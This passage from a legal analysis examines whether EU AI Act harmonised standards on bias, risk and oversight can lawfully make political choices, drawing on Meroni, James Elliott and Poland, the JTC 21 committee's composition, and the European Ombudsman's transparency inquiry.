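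The Court could eventually settle the scope of the bias standard in this way. If the final text still covers only "unwanted" bias and the Commission cites it, a national court could ask the Court whether such bias includes a criterion the provider chose deliberately, such as marking down career gaps. But the question would have to come up in a lawsuit first, and by then providers might have relied on the narrower interpretation for years.

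The drafts on bias, oversight and risk have none of these legal effects yet. People may ask the Commission for any draft it holds, but the argument that won in 2024 depended on those effects. People therefore gain their strongest right to read a standard only after the committee has chosen its metrics and thresholds, which is one reason the European Ombudsman's call for more openness during drafting matters.

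Common specifications avoid most of these difficulties because they are the Commission's own legal acts and appear in the Official Journal, so nobody would need to sue to find out whether they are law or to read them. For harmonised standards, the full reading would improve access and judicial review but make the committee's role harder to defend, since the EU treaties limit who may make law and how much of that power the legislature can delegate.

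## Which decisions EU law reserves to the legislature

The EU treaties do not mention standards bodies. Their most relevant limit on delegation is in Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the legislature authorise the Commission to supplement a law but reserves the "essential elements" to the law itself. Essential elements are choices that only the legislature (for the AI Act, Parliament and the Council) may make, unlike the "essential requirements" of product law, which are results that a product must achieve.

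Critics of the AI standards can combine this limit with older case law into an argument against delegation:

1. A cited harmonised standard has legal effects.
2. Turning a requirement such as "acceptable" risk into a precise clause involves political choices or interferes with fundamental rights.
3. EU law reserves such choices to the legislature.
4. A harmonised standard therefore cannot validly make them.

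The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Each of them is true of some clauses in a standard and doubtful for others.

### Can a voluntary standard have legal effects?

The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards*, which two lawyers wrote for the German economics ministry in 2020, defends the system mainly on the ground that nobody has to use a harmonised standard. On this view, a committee that drafts a standard exercises no more public power than someone who writes a respected textbook.

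However, the Court of Justice can find that a measure is meant to be binding even if it is labelled non-binding. In 2010 the Council adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, including "non-binding" guidelines on rescuing people and putting them ashore. In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), C-355/10, the Court held that these guidelines were meant to have binding effects because they formed part of an operational plan that the patrols had to follow.

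A cited AI standard is less binding than those guidelines because providers can ignore it, while patrols had to follow the plan. But market surveillance authorities cannot ignore the standard, and the Court relied on such effects in *James Elliott*. The first premise is therefore true, at least for authorities.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, call harmonised standards "quasi obligatory" for companies that want to stay competitive. The same standard can be optional for a large company but close to compulsory for a start-up, because the large company can spread the cost of an alternative over more products. For example, if developing and defending its own method of testing for bias cost a provider €110,000 more than following the standard, a large company that used the method in 50 products would pay an extra €2,200 per product,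 while a start-up with one product would pay the full €110,000.

A better test of whether a private standard has become law is whether companies could apply the legislation without it. High cost alone is not enough. The Legal Opinion accepts this test and, citing Commission guidance, states that essential requirements must be comprehensive and clear enough for companies to apply directly. In 2026 the legislature postponed most duties for high-risk AI by a year or more, partly because the standards were late, which suggests it doubted that providers could comply without them. The standards remain formally voluntary because the new dates are fixed and apply even if the standards never arrive, but fixed dates do not make the term "appropriate" any easier to apply.

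### Which choices are political?

The sea patrol case also contains the Court of Justice's fullest explanation of what a legislature must decide for itself. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, allowed additional surveillance measures as long as they supplemented only "non-essential elements". The Council used this power to let border guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. Parliament objected that such rules needed ordinary legislation, and the Court annulled them.

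The Court gave two reasons. First, deciding what the guards could do required weighing conflicting interests, and the same action might be permitted, compulsory or forbidden depending on the political choices made. Second, the powers interfered so seriously with the rights of the people on board that the legislature had to be involved. The Court also held that whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, taking into account the field concerned. It rejected the Council and the Commission's argument that the legislature decides which elements are essential.

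The test of weighing interests is more useful if it depends on how sharply the interests conflict and how much the decision affects people. Taken literally, it would reserve far too many decisions to the legislature. Even the dimensions of the toy cylinder balance a child's safety against a manufacturer's freedom to use small parts, and nobody thinks Parliament has to vote on them. The table applies the narrower reading to some possible clauses in AI standards. The classifications are estimates, because no court has considered such clauses.

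| Possible clause | Main conflict | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Systems record events in a common format | Hardly any | Technical |
| Providers calculate false-negative rates with a given formula | Hardly any, once somebody has defined an error | Technical |
| Test data for recruitment software include photographed CVs | Cost of testing against reliable results | Mostly technical, though it can change which products pass |
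| Software may shortlist women at a rate up to five points below men's | Applicants against employers, and applicants against each other | Political |
| Benefits software may wrongly refuse up to 2% of claimants in any group | Claimants against taxpayers, and minority against majority | Political |

The second premise therefore holds for only some clauses in a standard. Goodman (2023) gives a similar example from the draft AI Act in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*. Few people dispute that a medical AI tool should work for patients of every background, but they may well disagree about how much privacy to give up for a dataset that is "sufficiently representative". He doubts that standards bodies will answer such questions at all.

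The part of the premise about fundamental rights is weaker. The Council's rules gave border guards powers over people at sea. A lenient bias standard fails to prevent a harm but does not authorise it, because the employer gains no new power over applicants and a rejected woman can still sue under discrimination law.

A clause could still interfere with rights directly, for example by requiring providers to collect applicants' ethnicity or to log everything a worker types. For sensitive data, the legislature set the conditions in the Act itself, and the committee working on bias sensibly left them unchanged.

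### From scrap metal to short selling

The oldest authority for the third premise is *Meroni* (9/56), which the Court decided in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its required contributions to the scheme and won.

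In *Meroni*, the Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria. An institution may not delegate wide discretion, because this "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate". Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, stresses that the High Authority did not control how the bodies given these powers used them, and that the Court had no jurisdiction over their acts. *Meroni* has been controversial, but it has set the conditions for delegating power in the EU for more than sixty years, according to Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*.

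In 2014 the Court relaxed the doctrine for EU agencies. After the financial crisis, the legislature had empowered the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own, hoping the price will fall. The United Kingdom complained that this gave ESMA wide political discretion. The Court upheld the power because the legislation closely limited it, according to the Court's press release *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult another EU body, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months.

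Repasi concludes that an EU body may now exercise discretion if the EU legislature created the body and if conditions and criteria limit that discretion. Standards bodies compare poorly with ESMA on both points.

| | ESMA's power over short selling | Standards bodies' role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | EU agency | Private organisations |
| Trigger | A specified threat that national authorities have not dealt with | A request from the Commission |
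| Criteria | Listed in the legislation, with details the Commission can add | Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", with some detail in the request |
| Duration | Temporary, with a review at least every three months | Until someone revises the standard or withdraws its citation |
| Judicial review | Available against ESMA's measures | Available against the citation, uncertain for the standard itself |

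Standards bodies could still have some role under *Meroni*. The bodies in that case were also private, but the Court objected to the breadth of their discretion and the lack of control over it. A committee that chooses a log format or a formula is close to exercising the clearly defined powers that *Meroni* allows. If the same committee set the five-point limit on the gap between men and women, it would replace the legislature's choice with its own.

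The EU's own rules on standardisation reflect this concern. As Goodman notes, a recital of Regulation 1025/2012 and Commission guidance call for precise requirements so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them. The AI Act's requirements on bias and risk lack this precision, and the Commission's standardisation request adds little.

Defenders can also argue that nothing has been delegated, because standards bodies write thousands of documents on their own initiative and an AI standard gets its legal effect from the Commission's citation. The Legal Opinion reports that the Advocate General in *James Elliott*, Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, instead described the system as "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body. The Court agreed with him that it could interpret the standard but relied on different reasoning, so it did not settle whether *Meroni* applies.

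### Rights, platforms and upload filters

Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires any restriction on a Charter right to be "provided for by law", leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. The Court has interpreted this to mean that the legislation permitting an interference must itself define how far the interference may go. The legislation must also lay down clear and precise rules with minimum safeguards, especially if the interference results from an automated process. This seems to rule out letting a private committee set the limits of a right.

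*Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), C-401/19, shows that the requirement is less strict than it sounds. An EU copyright directive made online platforms liable for works that their users upload without permission. To avoid liability, they had to make their "best efforts", in line with "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep specified works off their sites. Poland argued that this left platforms free to install filters that would also block lawful content.

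The Court agreed that large platforms had to use filters in practice, because none of the EU institutions could name an alternative. It also rejected the institutions' argument that the platforms were responsible for any restriction on free expression, and attributed the restriction to the legislature. Yet it upheld the directive, because legislation may use open terms to keep pace with changing circumstances, and leaving the choice of measures to the platforms might even be necessary to respect their freedom to conduct a business.

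This is the best precedent for delegation under the AI Act. If a legislature can let video platforms decide how to filter speech, it can presumably let engineers decide how to test software for bias.

But the platforms were choosing how to reach a goal that the legislature had set. Under the directive, their measures must not block lawful uploads, and the Court noted that platforms must achieve this result, not just make their best efforts. Rightholders must first supply the relevant information about their works. Platforms need not monitor content generally, and users whose uploads they block can complain, have a person review the decision and go to court.

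The AI Act meets this condition better for discrimination than for risk. Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so a standard on how to find and reduce it mostly concerns means, provided it does not redefine discrimination. Article 9 requires acceptable risk but does not specify how many wrongful refusals are too many, so whoever sets that number is choosing the end. *Poland* therefore gives fairly good support to a procedural standard on bias, but much less to a standard that sets a level of acceptable risk.

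Platforms also get no presumption that their filters are lawful. The Court of Justice stressed that its ruling did not prejudge the measures platforms might choose. Likewise, a judgment upholding Article 40 of the AI Act would not validate every standard cited under it.

### Who takes responsibility for the choice?

Defenders of the system can point to a public authority at every stage. Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Act's requirements and chose to rely on standards. National governments vote on each standardisation request in a committee, and the Commission cannot adopt the request if a qualified majority opposes it. According to the Legal Opinion, a request that concerns health or safety also fails if the committee cannot reach a formal opinion.

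The Commission must assess a finished draft standard before citing it. A member state or the European Parliament can later file a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. Ministers routinely sign texts drafted by outside experts, and we do not usually conclude that the experts made the law. On this account, the standards bodies only propose standards, and the Commission takes responsibility for them by accepting them.

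This defence is persuasive only if the Commission examines the choices it accepts. The Legal Opinion casts doubt on this, arguing that the Commission should generally compare a standard with the request and the legislation, looking mainly at formal aspects, completeness and logical consistency. The Commission may not substitute its own technical rules for those the standards bodies have agreed. Under such a review, an official could confirm that a draft has a clause on disparities between men and women without asking whether five points is the right limit, which would leave that choice to the committee alone.

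In 2018 the Commission took a broader view, stating that after *James Elliott* it had to pay particular attention to the content of standards and to whether their development had been inclusive. The Legal Opinion considers that the EU is not liable for errors in a standard but may be liable for the Commission's own decisions. A wider review could therefore expose the EU to more claims, which gives the Commission some reason to limit its review, although such claims would usually fail for reasons such as lack of causation.

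National governments also have limited control. They vote on a request for a standard before anyone has written the standard. Governments that approved the AI request could tell from its two sentences on human oversight that the standard would cover Article 14, but not how many errors an overseer would be allowed to miss. They can formally object once the standard is written, but the Commission decides on those objections.

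The Court annulled the rules on sea patrols because they contained essential elements, even though the Council, which consists of ministers from every member state, had adopted them and Parliament had the chance to veto them. If a limit on wrongful benefit refusals is an essential element, the Commission cannot set it either, whether by citing a standard or by adopting common specifications, no matter how thorough its review.

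Common specifications would therefore answer the objection from *Meroni*, since a public body would make the choice, but not the objection about essential elements. Only legislation, such as an amendment to the Act, would answer both. The legislature could set the interests to protect, the groups to compare and a maximum level of harm, and let the Commission or a standards body work out the rest within those limits. However, border guards' powers are a more obvious case for legislation than error rates, and the Court might well allow the Commission more discretion in a field as technical as AI.

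### Germany's floors

Germany tested the system of objections and court review in a dispute over construction products. In 2015 it objected to six harmonised standards that it considered inadequate, including those for wood flooring and indoor sports surfaces. The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Construction products* (2017) explains that companies laying floors in nurseries and gymnasiums could no longer check whether the products gave off harmful substances. The Commission had also removed references to additional national requirements from the standards.

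The Commission rejected Germany's requests on these two standards. It kept the flooring standard in the Official Journal with a restriction, according to the title of *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/133* (2017). Germany sued in April 2017 (T-229/17) and lost in the General Court two years later. According to EUWID's *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards* (2019), a wood industry press report, the court treated additional national requirements for products covered by harmonised standards as inadmissible. Germany lost a second action over standards for storage tanks (T-53/18), and in December 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed its appeals in both cases.

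The dispute shows that a member state can get a court to review the Commission's decision on a standard, but that this may achieve little. The final judgment came more than five years after Germany's objection, and Germany could not fill the gaps in the standards with its own requirements. The case did not settle whether the standards contained choices reserved to the legislature, because Germany's complaint was that they covered too little.

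Under EU construction law, a manufacturer must use a harmonised standard that covers its product, whereas the AI Act does not require providers to use harmonised standards. If Germany thought a cited bias standard too lenient, its authorities could still try to rebut the presumption of conformity, but probably only one product at a time. The presumption would continue to apply to all other products that followed the standard.

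### Who can challenge an AI standard

A challenge can take several routes, most of which go through the Commission's decision to cite the standard and not through the standard itself.

| Route | Who can use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action to annul the citation | Member states, Parliament and the Council | Short deadline |
| The same action | Companies, associations and individuals | They must show that the decision directly concerns them |
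| Formal objection, followed by an action against the Commission's decision on it | Member states and Parliament | Slow |
| Question from a national court to the Court of Justice | Anyone in a lawsuit that depends on the standard | Finding such a lawsuit |
| Action against the Commission for failing to cite a standard | Member states | Helps only those who want the standard cited |

Member states and EU institutions have the easiest access to the Court of Justice because they do not have to prove any interest in the case. They can sue even if they did nothing to stop the decision earlier. In the sea patrol case, the Council argued that Parliament should have used its veto, but the Court held that Parliament's right to sue did not depend on its earlier position.

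An annulment action must be brought within two months, and the courts' rules add 24 days for acts published in the Official Journal. For EN 18286, which the Commission cited in mid-October 2026, the period should end in early January 2027. A government that misses the deadline can still file a formal objection and challenge the Commission's answer. Germany did this nine years after the standard on sports surfaces appeared, as the date in the European Commission's *Formal Objection against EN 14904:2006* shows.

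Private applicants would find it much harder to challenge a citation. A woman rejected by recruitment software could hardly show that citing a bias standard directly changed her legal position. She could complain to a market surveillance authority instead. If the authority refused to act because of the presumption of conformity, she could contest the refusal in a national court, where national law allows it, and that court could ask the Court of Justice whether the citation was valid. The Dutch anti-smoking foundation took a similar route over cigarette filters, and its case was still unfinished after eight years.

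The same question could arise if an authority ordered a product off the market because it considered the cited standard too lenient. The provider could challenge the order by relying on the presumption, and the authority could reply that the citation was invalid because the standard made a choice reserved to the legislature. This may be the most likely way for the issue to reach the Court, since both sides would have the money and motive to pursue it.

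When the Court annulled the rules on sea patrols, it kept their effects in place until new rules were ready. It could do the same after a successful challenge to an AI standard on which hundreds of companies had relied.

### No ruling on the AI Act yet

No EU court is known to have applied these doctrines to the AI Act. Courts have had little opportunity, since most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply and the only cited AI standard, on quality management, would make a poor test case. The standards on bias and risk will be better test cases.

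Gornet and Maxwell expect standards to fail for a more basic reason. They argue that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights through a technical standard, because violations depend on context and a judge has to establish them. They are right that nobody can certify that a product will never violate anyone's rights, but the presumption of conformity covers only the Act's requirements, and an authority can rebut it.

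If a suitable case arises, the Court will probably try to avoid striking down Article 40. In *Poland* it repeated the general principle that when a text allows more than one interpretation, judges should prefer one that keeps it valid. The Court could interpret the presumption narrowly, so that a cited standard covers how a provider measures and documents a disparity but not whether the disparity is acceptable. Authorities could then challenge the size of the disparity directly, and the committee's work on methods would keep its legal effect.

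## How the AI standards are being written and reviewed

The Court of Justice would have few objections to a standard that involved no political choices. Research on JTC 21 suggests that its members have mostly tried to avoid making such choices.

### Why the drafts stay general

In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) traced how Europe turns ethical principles into legal duties and then into technical criteria. She analysed 436 AI ethics charters, which are non-binding statements of principle, and found that some principles had spread to every kind of organisation while others remained specific to a few. She then studied the AI Act and the standards meant to support it, and interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they draft and negotiate.

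Gornet concludes that standards bodies are "playing it safe" by keeping their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. The resulting standards repeat the ethics charters and are too imprecise for a company to apply. She thought the draft "AI trustworthiness framework", which covers subjects such as logging and human oversight, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

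The interviews suggest that the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. They also suggest that large companies could afford to send teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

The committee's timetable is easier to meet with a team. According to ETUC, JTC 21 circulated a revised draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in December 2025. Members had until 4 January to ask the working group to reconsider a point, and the group dealt with their requests on 7 and 9 January. In March, the group responsible for quality management planned to spend five days in London on disputed comments. A company can divide this work among several employees, but an academic working alone has to work through the Christmas holidays or leave some points unchallenged.

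Gornet last updated her thesis in March 2025, before the current drafts on risk and oversight went to public enquiry. Her interviews are good evidence of how the experts experienced the work, but they cannot show what the final texts will contain. The later drafts partly support her account, since the risk management draft lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. However, the oversight draft goes further than an ethics charter by including tests for automation bias.

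In their white paper, Bisconti and Galisai are more optimistic about what a committee can specify. They acknowledge that providers often rely on data others collected, that models change after release, and that a small shift in the data can sharply reduce performance. They still think independent laboratories could repeat the same checks. A laboratory would first run the software with fixed settings to get a baseline. It would then vary the conditions in a controlled way, measure how much the results change, and report the uncertainty. The provider would define in advance which changes to the software require a new test.

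Even a repeatable check can involve a value judgment. Suppose a ministry has capped wrongful benefit refusals at 2%, and the software wrongly refuses 18 of 1,000 entitled claimants in a test. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 2.8%. If the software passes whenever the measured rate is below 2%, claimants bear the risk that the true rate is higher. If the whole range has to be below 2%, a provider with the same measured rate would need about 19,000 test cases to pass. Statisticians can calculate the range and the number of test cases, but someone else has to decide whether uncertainty should count in favour of the provider or the claimants.

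The white paper therefore conflicts less with Gornet's thesis than it seems to. Bisconti and Galisai show how a committee could specify measurements, while Gornet found that committees avoid deciding which results are good enough. Their scheme also leaves that decision out of the general standards, and Gornet, like them, recommends writing standards for specific uses.

When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. This could work for a chatbot whose mistakes users notice and report. It is less suitable for benefits software, because the first claimants would bear the errors and many would never appeal.

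### The review of February 2025

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act in February 2025. About a dozen officials from its digital department and the Joint Research Centre took part. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say whether the requirements were too general or too detailed, but Gornet's findings from the same period suggest they were too general.

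These faults were basic, and the original deadline was only two months away. A committee that has not settled which standard covers what may have to rewrite several drafts together, which takes longer than correcting a formula. The review probably saved time later, because the experts learned what the Commission expected before they submitted final texts.

The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but for AI it chose to use its own staff. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They have no vote, but they comment on drafts and help the experts understand the Act. The Commission believes this catches problems early. When it relied on consultants, standards often reached the final assessment with faults that led the Commission to reject them or ask for revisions.

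### Three criteria and one open word

Officials used a checklist for the February review and will use it again for the final assessment. The European Commission had agreed the checklist with CEN and CENELEC to guide its consultants. Under the criteria the Commission described, a standard should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably, should leave no arbitrary choices, and should let anyone verify compliance objectively.

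It is hard to write a clause on a value-laden requirement that meets all these criteria. The table applies them to four ways of writing a clause on wrongful benefit refusals.

| Possible clause | Avoids interpreting the Act? | Leaves no arbitrary choice? | Objectively verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining risk of wrongful refusal is acceptable | Yes, but it merely repeats the Act | No | No |
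| The software wrongly refuses at most 2% of entitled claimants in any group | No, because it decides what "acceptable" means | Yes | Yes |
| The provider sets a limit before testing, gives reasons and meets the limit | Yes | No, because one provider may choose 1% and another 10% | Yes |
| The provider measures the rate in each group by a fixed method and declares it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last clause meets all three criteria, because it does not specify whether the rate is acceptable. The 2% clause would also meet them if the legislature had already set that limit, since the committee would then only be applying it. A standard can therefore satisfy the whole checklist on a value-laden requirement only if another body has made the value judgment or the standard does not address it.

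The Commission could reply that this reads too much into the word "interpreting". The criterion may only mean that a committee should not redefine legal terms or change the Act's scope, and it is worded as something to avoid, not as a strict ban. The Commission itself asked for "detailed technical specifications of the essential requirements", and writing these requires some view of what the requirements mean. Nobody objected when the size of the toy cylinder was chosen, although that also involved interpreting the law.

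On this more lenient reading, the 2% clause would pass, but none of the criteria the Commission described would help an official decide whether 2% is the right limit. Officials can use them to spot a vague clause or an unreliable test more easily than a badly chosen number. The Commission also plans to assess whether each standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection", but for acceptable risk, officials would first have to decide what that level should be.

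The checklist may explain part of what Gornet observed. An expert who proposes a number may be told that the standard interprets the law, and one who copies the Act's wording may be told that it repeats the law. The safest option is to require providers to follow a procedure. The experts may therefore have kept the drafts general partly to follow instructions, and not only to avoid hard choices.

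Another criterion, that requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources, also fits toys better than AI. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, because Article 17 requires a quality management system. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so it evidently applies the criterion flexibly when the Act itself regulates the company. It may need to be as flexible about human oversight, which depends on the overseer's training and on having enough time for each case.

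Commission officials explain the Act to committee members during meetings, so the committee cannot avoid interpretation altogether. If an official told the working group on risk that providers may consider cost when judging whether a risk is acceptable, that advice could shape the standard. A benefit claimant would have no way to find out about it, because the public cannot read the minutes.

### Counting the committee

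The public cannot read JTC 21's membership list either, so it is hard to establish whose interests its members represent. Euronews reported in January 2025 that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had made its own count and found that civil society made up 9% of the members. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

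Both figures could be correct, because the Observatory's figure covers civil society alone, while the Commission's combines four groups. If civil society accounts for 9%, the other three groups would need just over 41% to bring the total above half. The survey result therefore does not show that consumer groups or trade unions are well represented.

The word "independents" could also hide a good deal. A self-employed consultant may call herself independent even if AI companies pay most of her fees. In an invented example, a committee has 100 members:

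| Members | Number |
|---|---|
| Company employees | 42 |
| Consultants | 14 |
| Academics | 20 |
| Public authorities | 15 |
| Civil society | 9 |

Counting the consultants as industry gives industry 56% of the members, while counting them as independents gives the Commission's four groups 58%. Small Business Standards is similarly hard to classify. It represents small companies, but EU law treats it as one of the groups whose participation in standardisation needs support, alongside consumer, environmental and trade union organisations.

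The samples differ too, since the Observatory counted members while the survey also covered observers. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible people responded, and they may not have been representative. Suppose 74 of them, just over half, belonged to the Commission's four groups. Those groups could then make up anywhere from 38% of all eligible people, if the 49 who did not respond all worked in industry, to 63%, if none of them did. The survey is therefore compatible with an industry majority.

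Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the European Commission has no official statistics and the membership list on the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The number of people involved is fairly clear. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 countries registered for the committee's plenary meeting in November 2025.

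Headcounts are only a rough guide to influence. A company with three employees on the committee can cover three drafts at once, while a charity's only expert has to choose one. National standards bodies vote on the finished drafts, so a majority of the experts cannot adopt one on their own. But the experts write those drafts, and an option that the working group drops early may never come to a vote.

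Some groups other than large technology companies have significant roles in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation, has experts in every working group, and ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since it began in January 2023. Other active participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

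The EU pays for some of this work. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these grants cover all their standardisation work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of specialist skills.

### The argument over industry's role

The European Commission defends a central role for industry by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people with technical training and industry experience. It adds that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, because they want the legal certainty that comes with the presumption of conformity.

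Expertise is a good reason to have engineers on the committee. Someone who has maintained recruitment software will know which errors tests miss and which records help an investigator. But knowing how to reduce wrongful refusals gives no one special authority to decide how many are acceptable. The judges in *Pfizer* made much the same distinction between scientists and politicians.

The argument about users is weaker. If having a stake in the outcome justifies a place on the committee, the job applicants and benefit claimants affected by the standard have at least as good a claim as the companies that follow it.

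The Observatory objects to the delegation itself. It told Euronews that leaving public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic", because standards had never before been used to implement requirements on fundamental rights. The EU's radio equipment rules are an exception, but standards have not been used this way on such a scale before. The Observatory also argues that because cited standards are part of EU law, the process that produces them should be open and balanced. It wants the Commission to apply rules to this process like those for the expert groups that advise it on new laws and policies.

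The Commission rejected this proposal mainly because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. This is a convincing objection to that rule, but several of the Observatory's demands required only disclosure and would not exclude anyone. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

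The Commission replied that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Standards bodies sell their documents, so they might lose money by publishing complete drafts, but they are very unlikely to lose any by publishing a list of members and their employers.

The standards bodies' code of conduct does not let participants reveal who provided information that is not in the official minutes, unless that person agrees. This lets an engineer admit that a rival's method is better without being named in the press. That is a good reason to keep individual remarks private, but not to keep the committee's membership secret.

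CEN and CENELEC consider JTC 21 more open than most of their committees. They point to its public website, its LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. But according to the newsletter, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, and readers who want details should ask their national standards body. The public enquiry comes only after the working group has made most of its choices.

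### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Observatory first took its objections to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the committee shares its minutes and list of participants with its experts but not with the public. The Commission cited data protection and copyright, and added that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

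In May 2025 the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management. In August the Commission replied that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Yet five officials in the responsible Commission unit can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform. Regulation 1049/2001 covers only documents that an institution holds, so public access may depend on whether reading a file on someone else's platform counts as holding it. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider its answer.

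By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September and sent the Commission 13 questions. She found it difficult to reconcile the Commission's denial of responsibility with *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of standards bodies.

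In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. It described its role as central before, during and after drafting. This was a clear change of emphasis, although the Commission maintained that the Observatory had quoted its earlier answer incompletely. The Commission still refused access to drafts and minutes. It argued that the 2024 judgment on access to cited standards did not apply to these documents because they have no legal effects, and that it had to refuse access to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

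The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, points out a gap in this argument. The Commission is right that the Court's 2024 judgment does not require it to release agendas, minutes or lists of participants, but the Court did not decide whether there could be an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

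Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 after finding no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

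The European Ombudsman's finding on the Commission's review deserves some weight because she did not have to rely on the Commission's description alone. She asked to inspect the results of the interim reviews and a list of JTC 21 members with their affiliations, and the Commission gave her extensive documents, some of them from the standards bodies. But when she decided the case, the Commission had cited only the standard on quality management, so she could not yet see how it would respond to a finished standard that set, or avoided setting, a limit on bias or residual risk.

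Her decision concerns only the Commission's conduct. It does not establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests, and her suggestions are not binding on the Commission or the standards bodies.

The Commission has some ways to act on her suggestions. CEN and CENELEC must already report to it every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. It could ask them to add the number of experts from each kind of organisation, with consultants listed separately. Parliament and the Council could go further by adding disclosure duties to the Commission's proposal to replace the regulation that governs the standardisation system. Adach (2026) welcomes that proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a commentary for the think tank OpenForum Europe.

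Any such changes will probably come too late for people who wanted to follow how the working group drafted the risk management standard. The German public enquiry on that draft closed two weeks before the Ombudsman's decision.

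## Dividing the work between legislators, courts and standards bodies

Publishing JTC 21's membership list would show who makes the choices in the AI standards, but not whether a committee should make them. Consumer organisations, academics and others have proposed different ways to divide the work. To compare these proposals, suppose the bias standard contained this clause for recruitment software: "the selection rate of any group shall be at least 80% of the highest group's rate". This would turn the American four-fifths rule from a reason to investigate into a condition that products must meet.

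### What the clause leaves open

The clause clearly settles two of the five decisions that go into a specification. It sets a quantity (the ratio between selection rates) and a threshold (80%). It is vague about whom to protect, because "any group" could mean the two sexes, every ethnic group or every combination of sex, age and ethnicity. It contains no method of measurement. It also allows no exceptions, so a provider could not justify a ratio of 75% by showing that the job needs a rare qualification.

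The method of measurement can determine the result. Suppose a provider tests software on ten groups of 50 applicants, and the software gives every applicant the same 30% chance of reaching the shortlist. Each group should have about 15 people on it, but by chance the luckiest group will typically have about 20 and the unluckiest about 10. The ratio of the lowest to the highest is then about 50%, and the software fails even though it treats everyone alike. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the typical ratio is about 94% and the software passes. Somebody therefore has to set a minimum group size. That choice involves values as well as statistics, because a minimum of 500 could drop a small minority from the test altogether.

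### Keeping rights out of standards

ANEC and BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer associations, propose the strictest limits on what standards may cover. In *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), they call for a list of subjects that harmonised standards may not address. It includes defining or legally interpreting ethical values and Charter rights, matters of religion or ideology, and "the domain of social partners", meaning matters for employers and trade unions to settle. They suggest modelling the list on DIN 820-1, a German standard on the principles of standardisation.

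ANEC and BEUC also want to require legislators to set precise legal requirements in any law that relies on harmonised standards. At present, only a recital calls for this. Under their proposals, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would examine each legislative proposal before publication to see whether it handed lawmaking to standards bodies. A new board with expertise beyond engineering would help the Commission check the finished draft standards.

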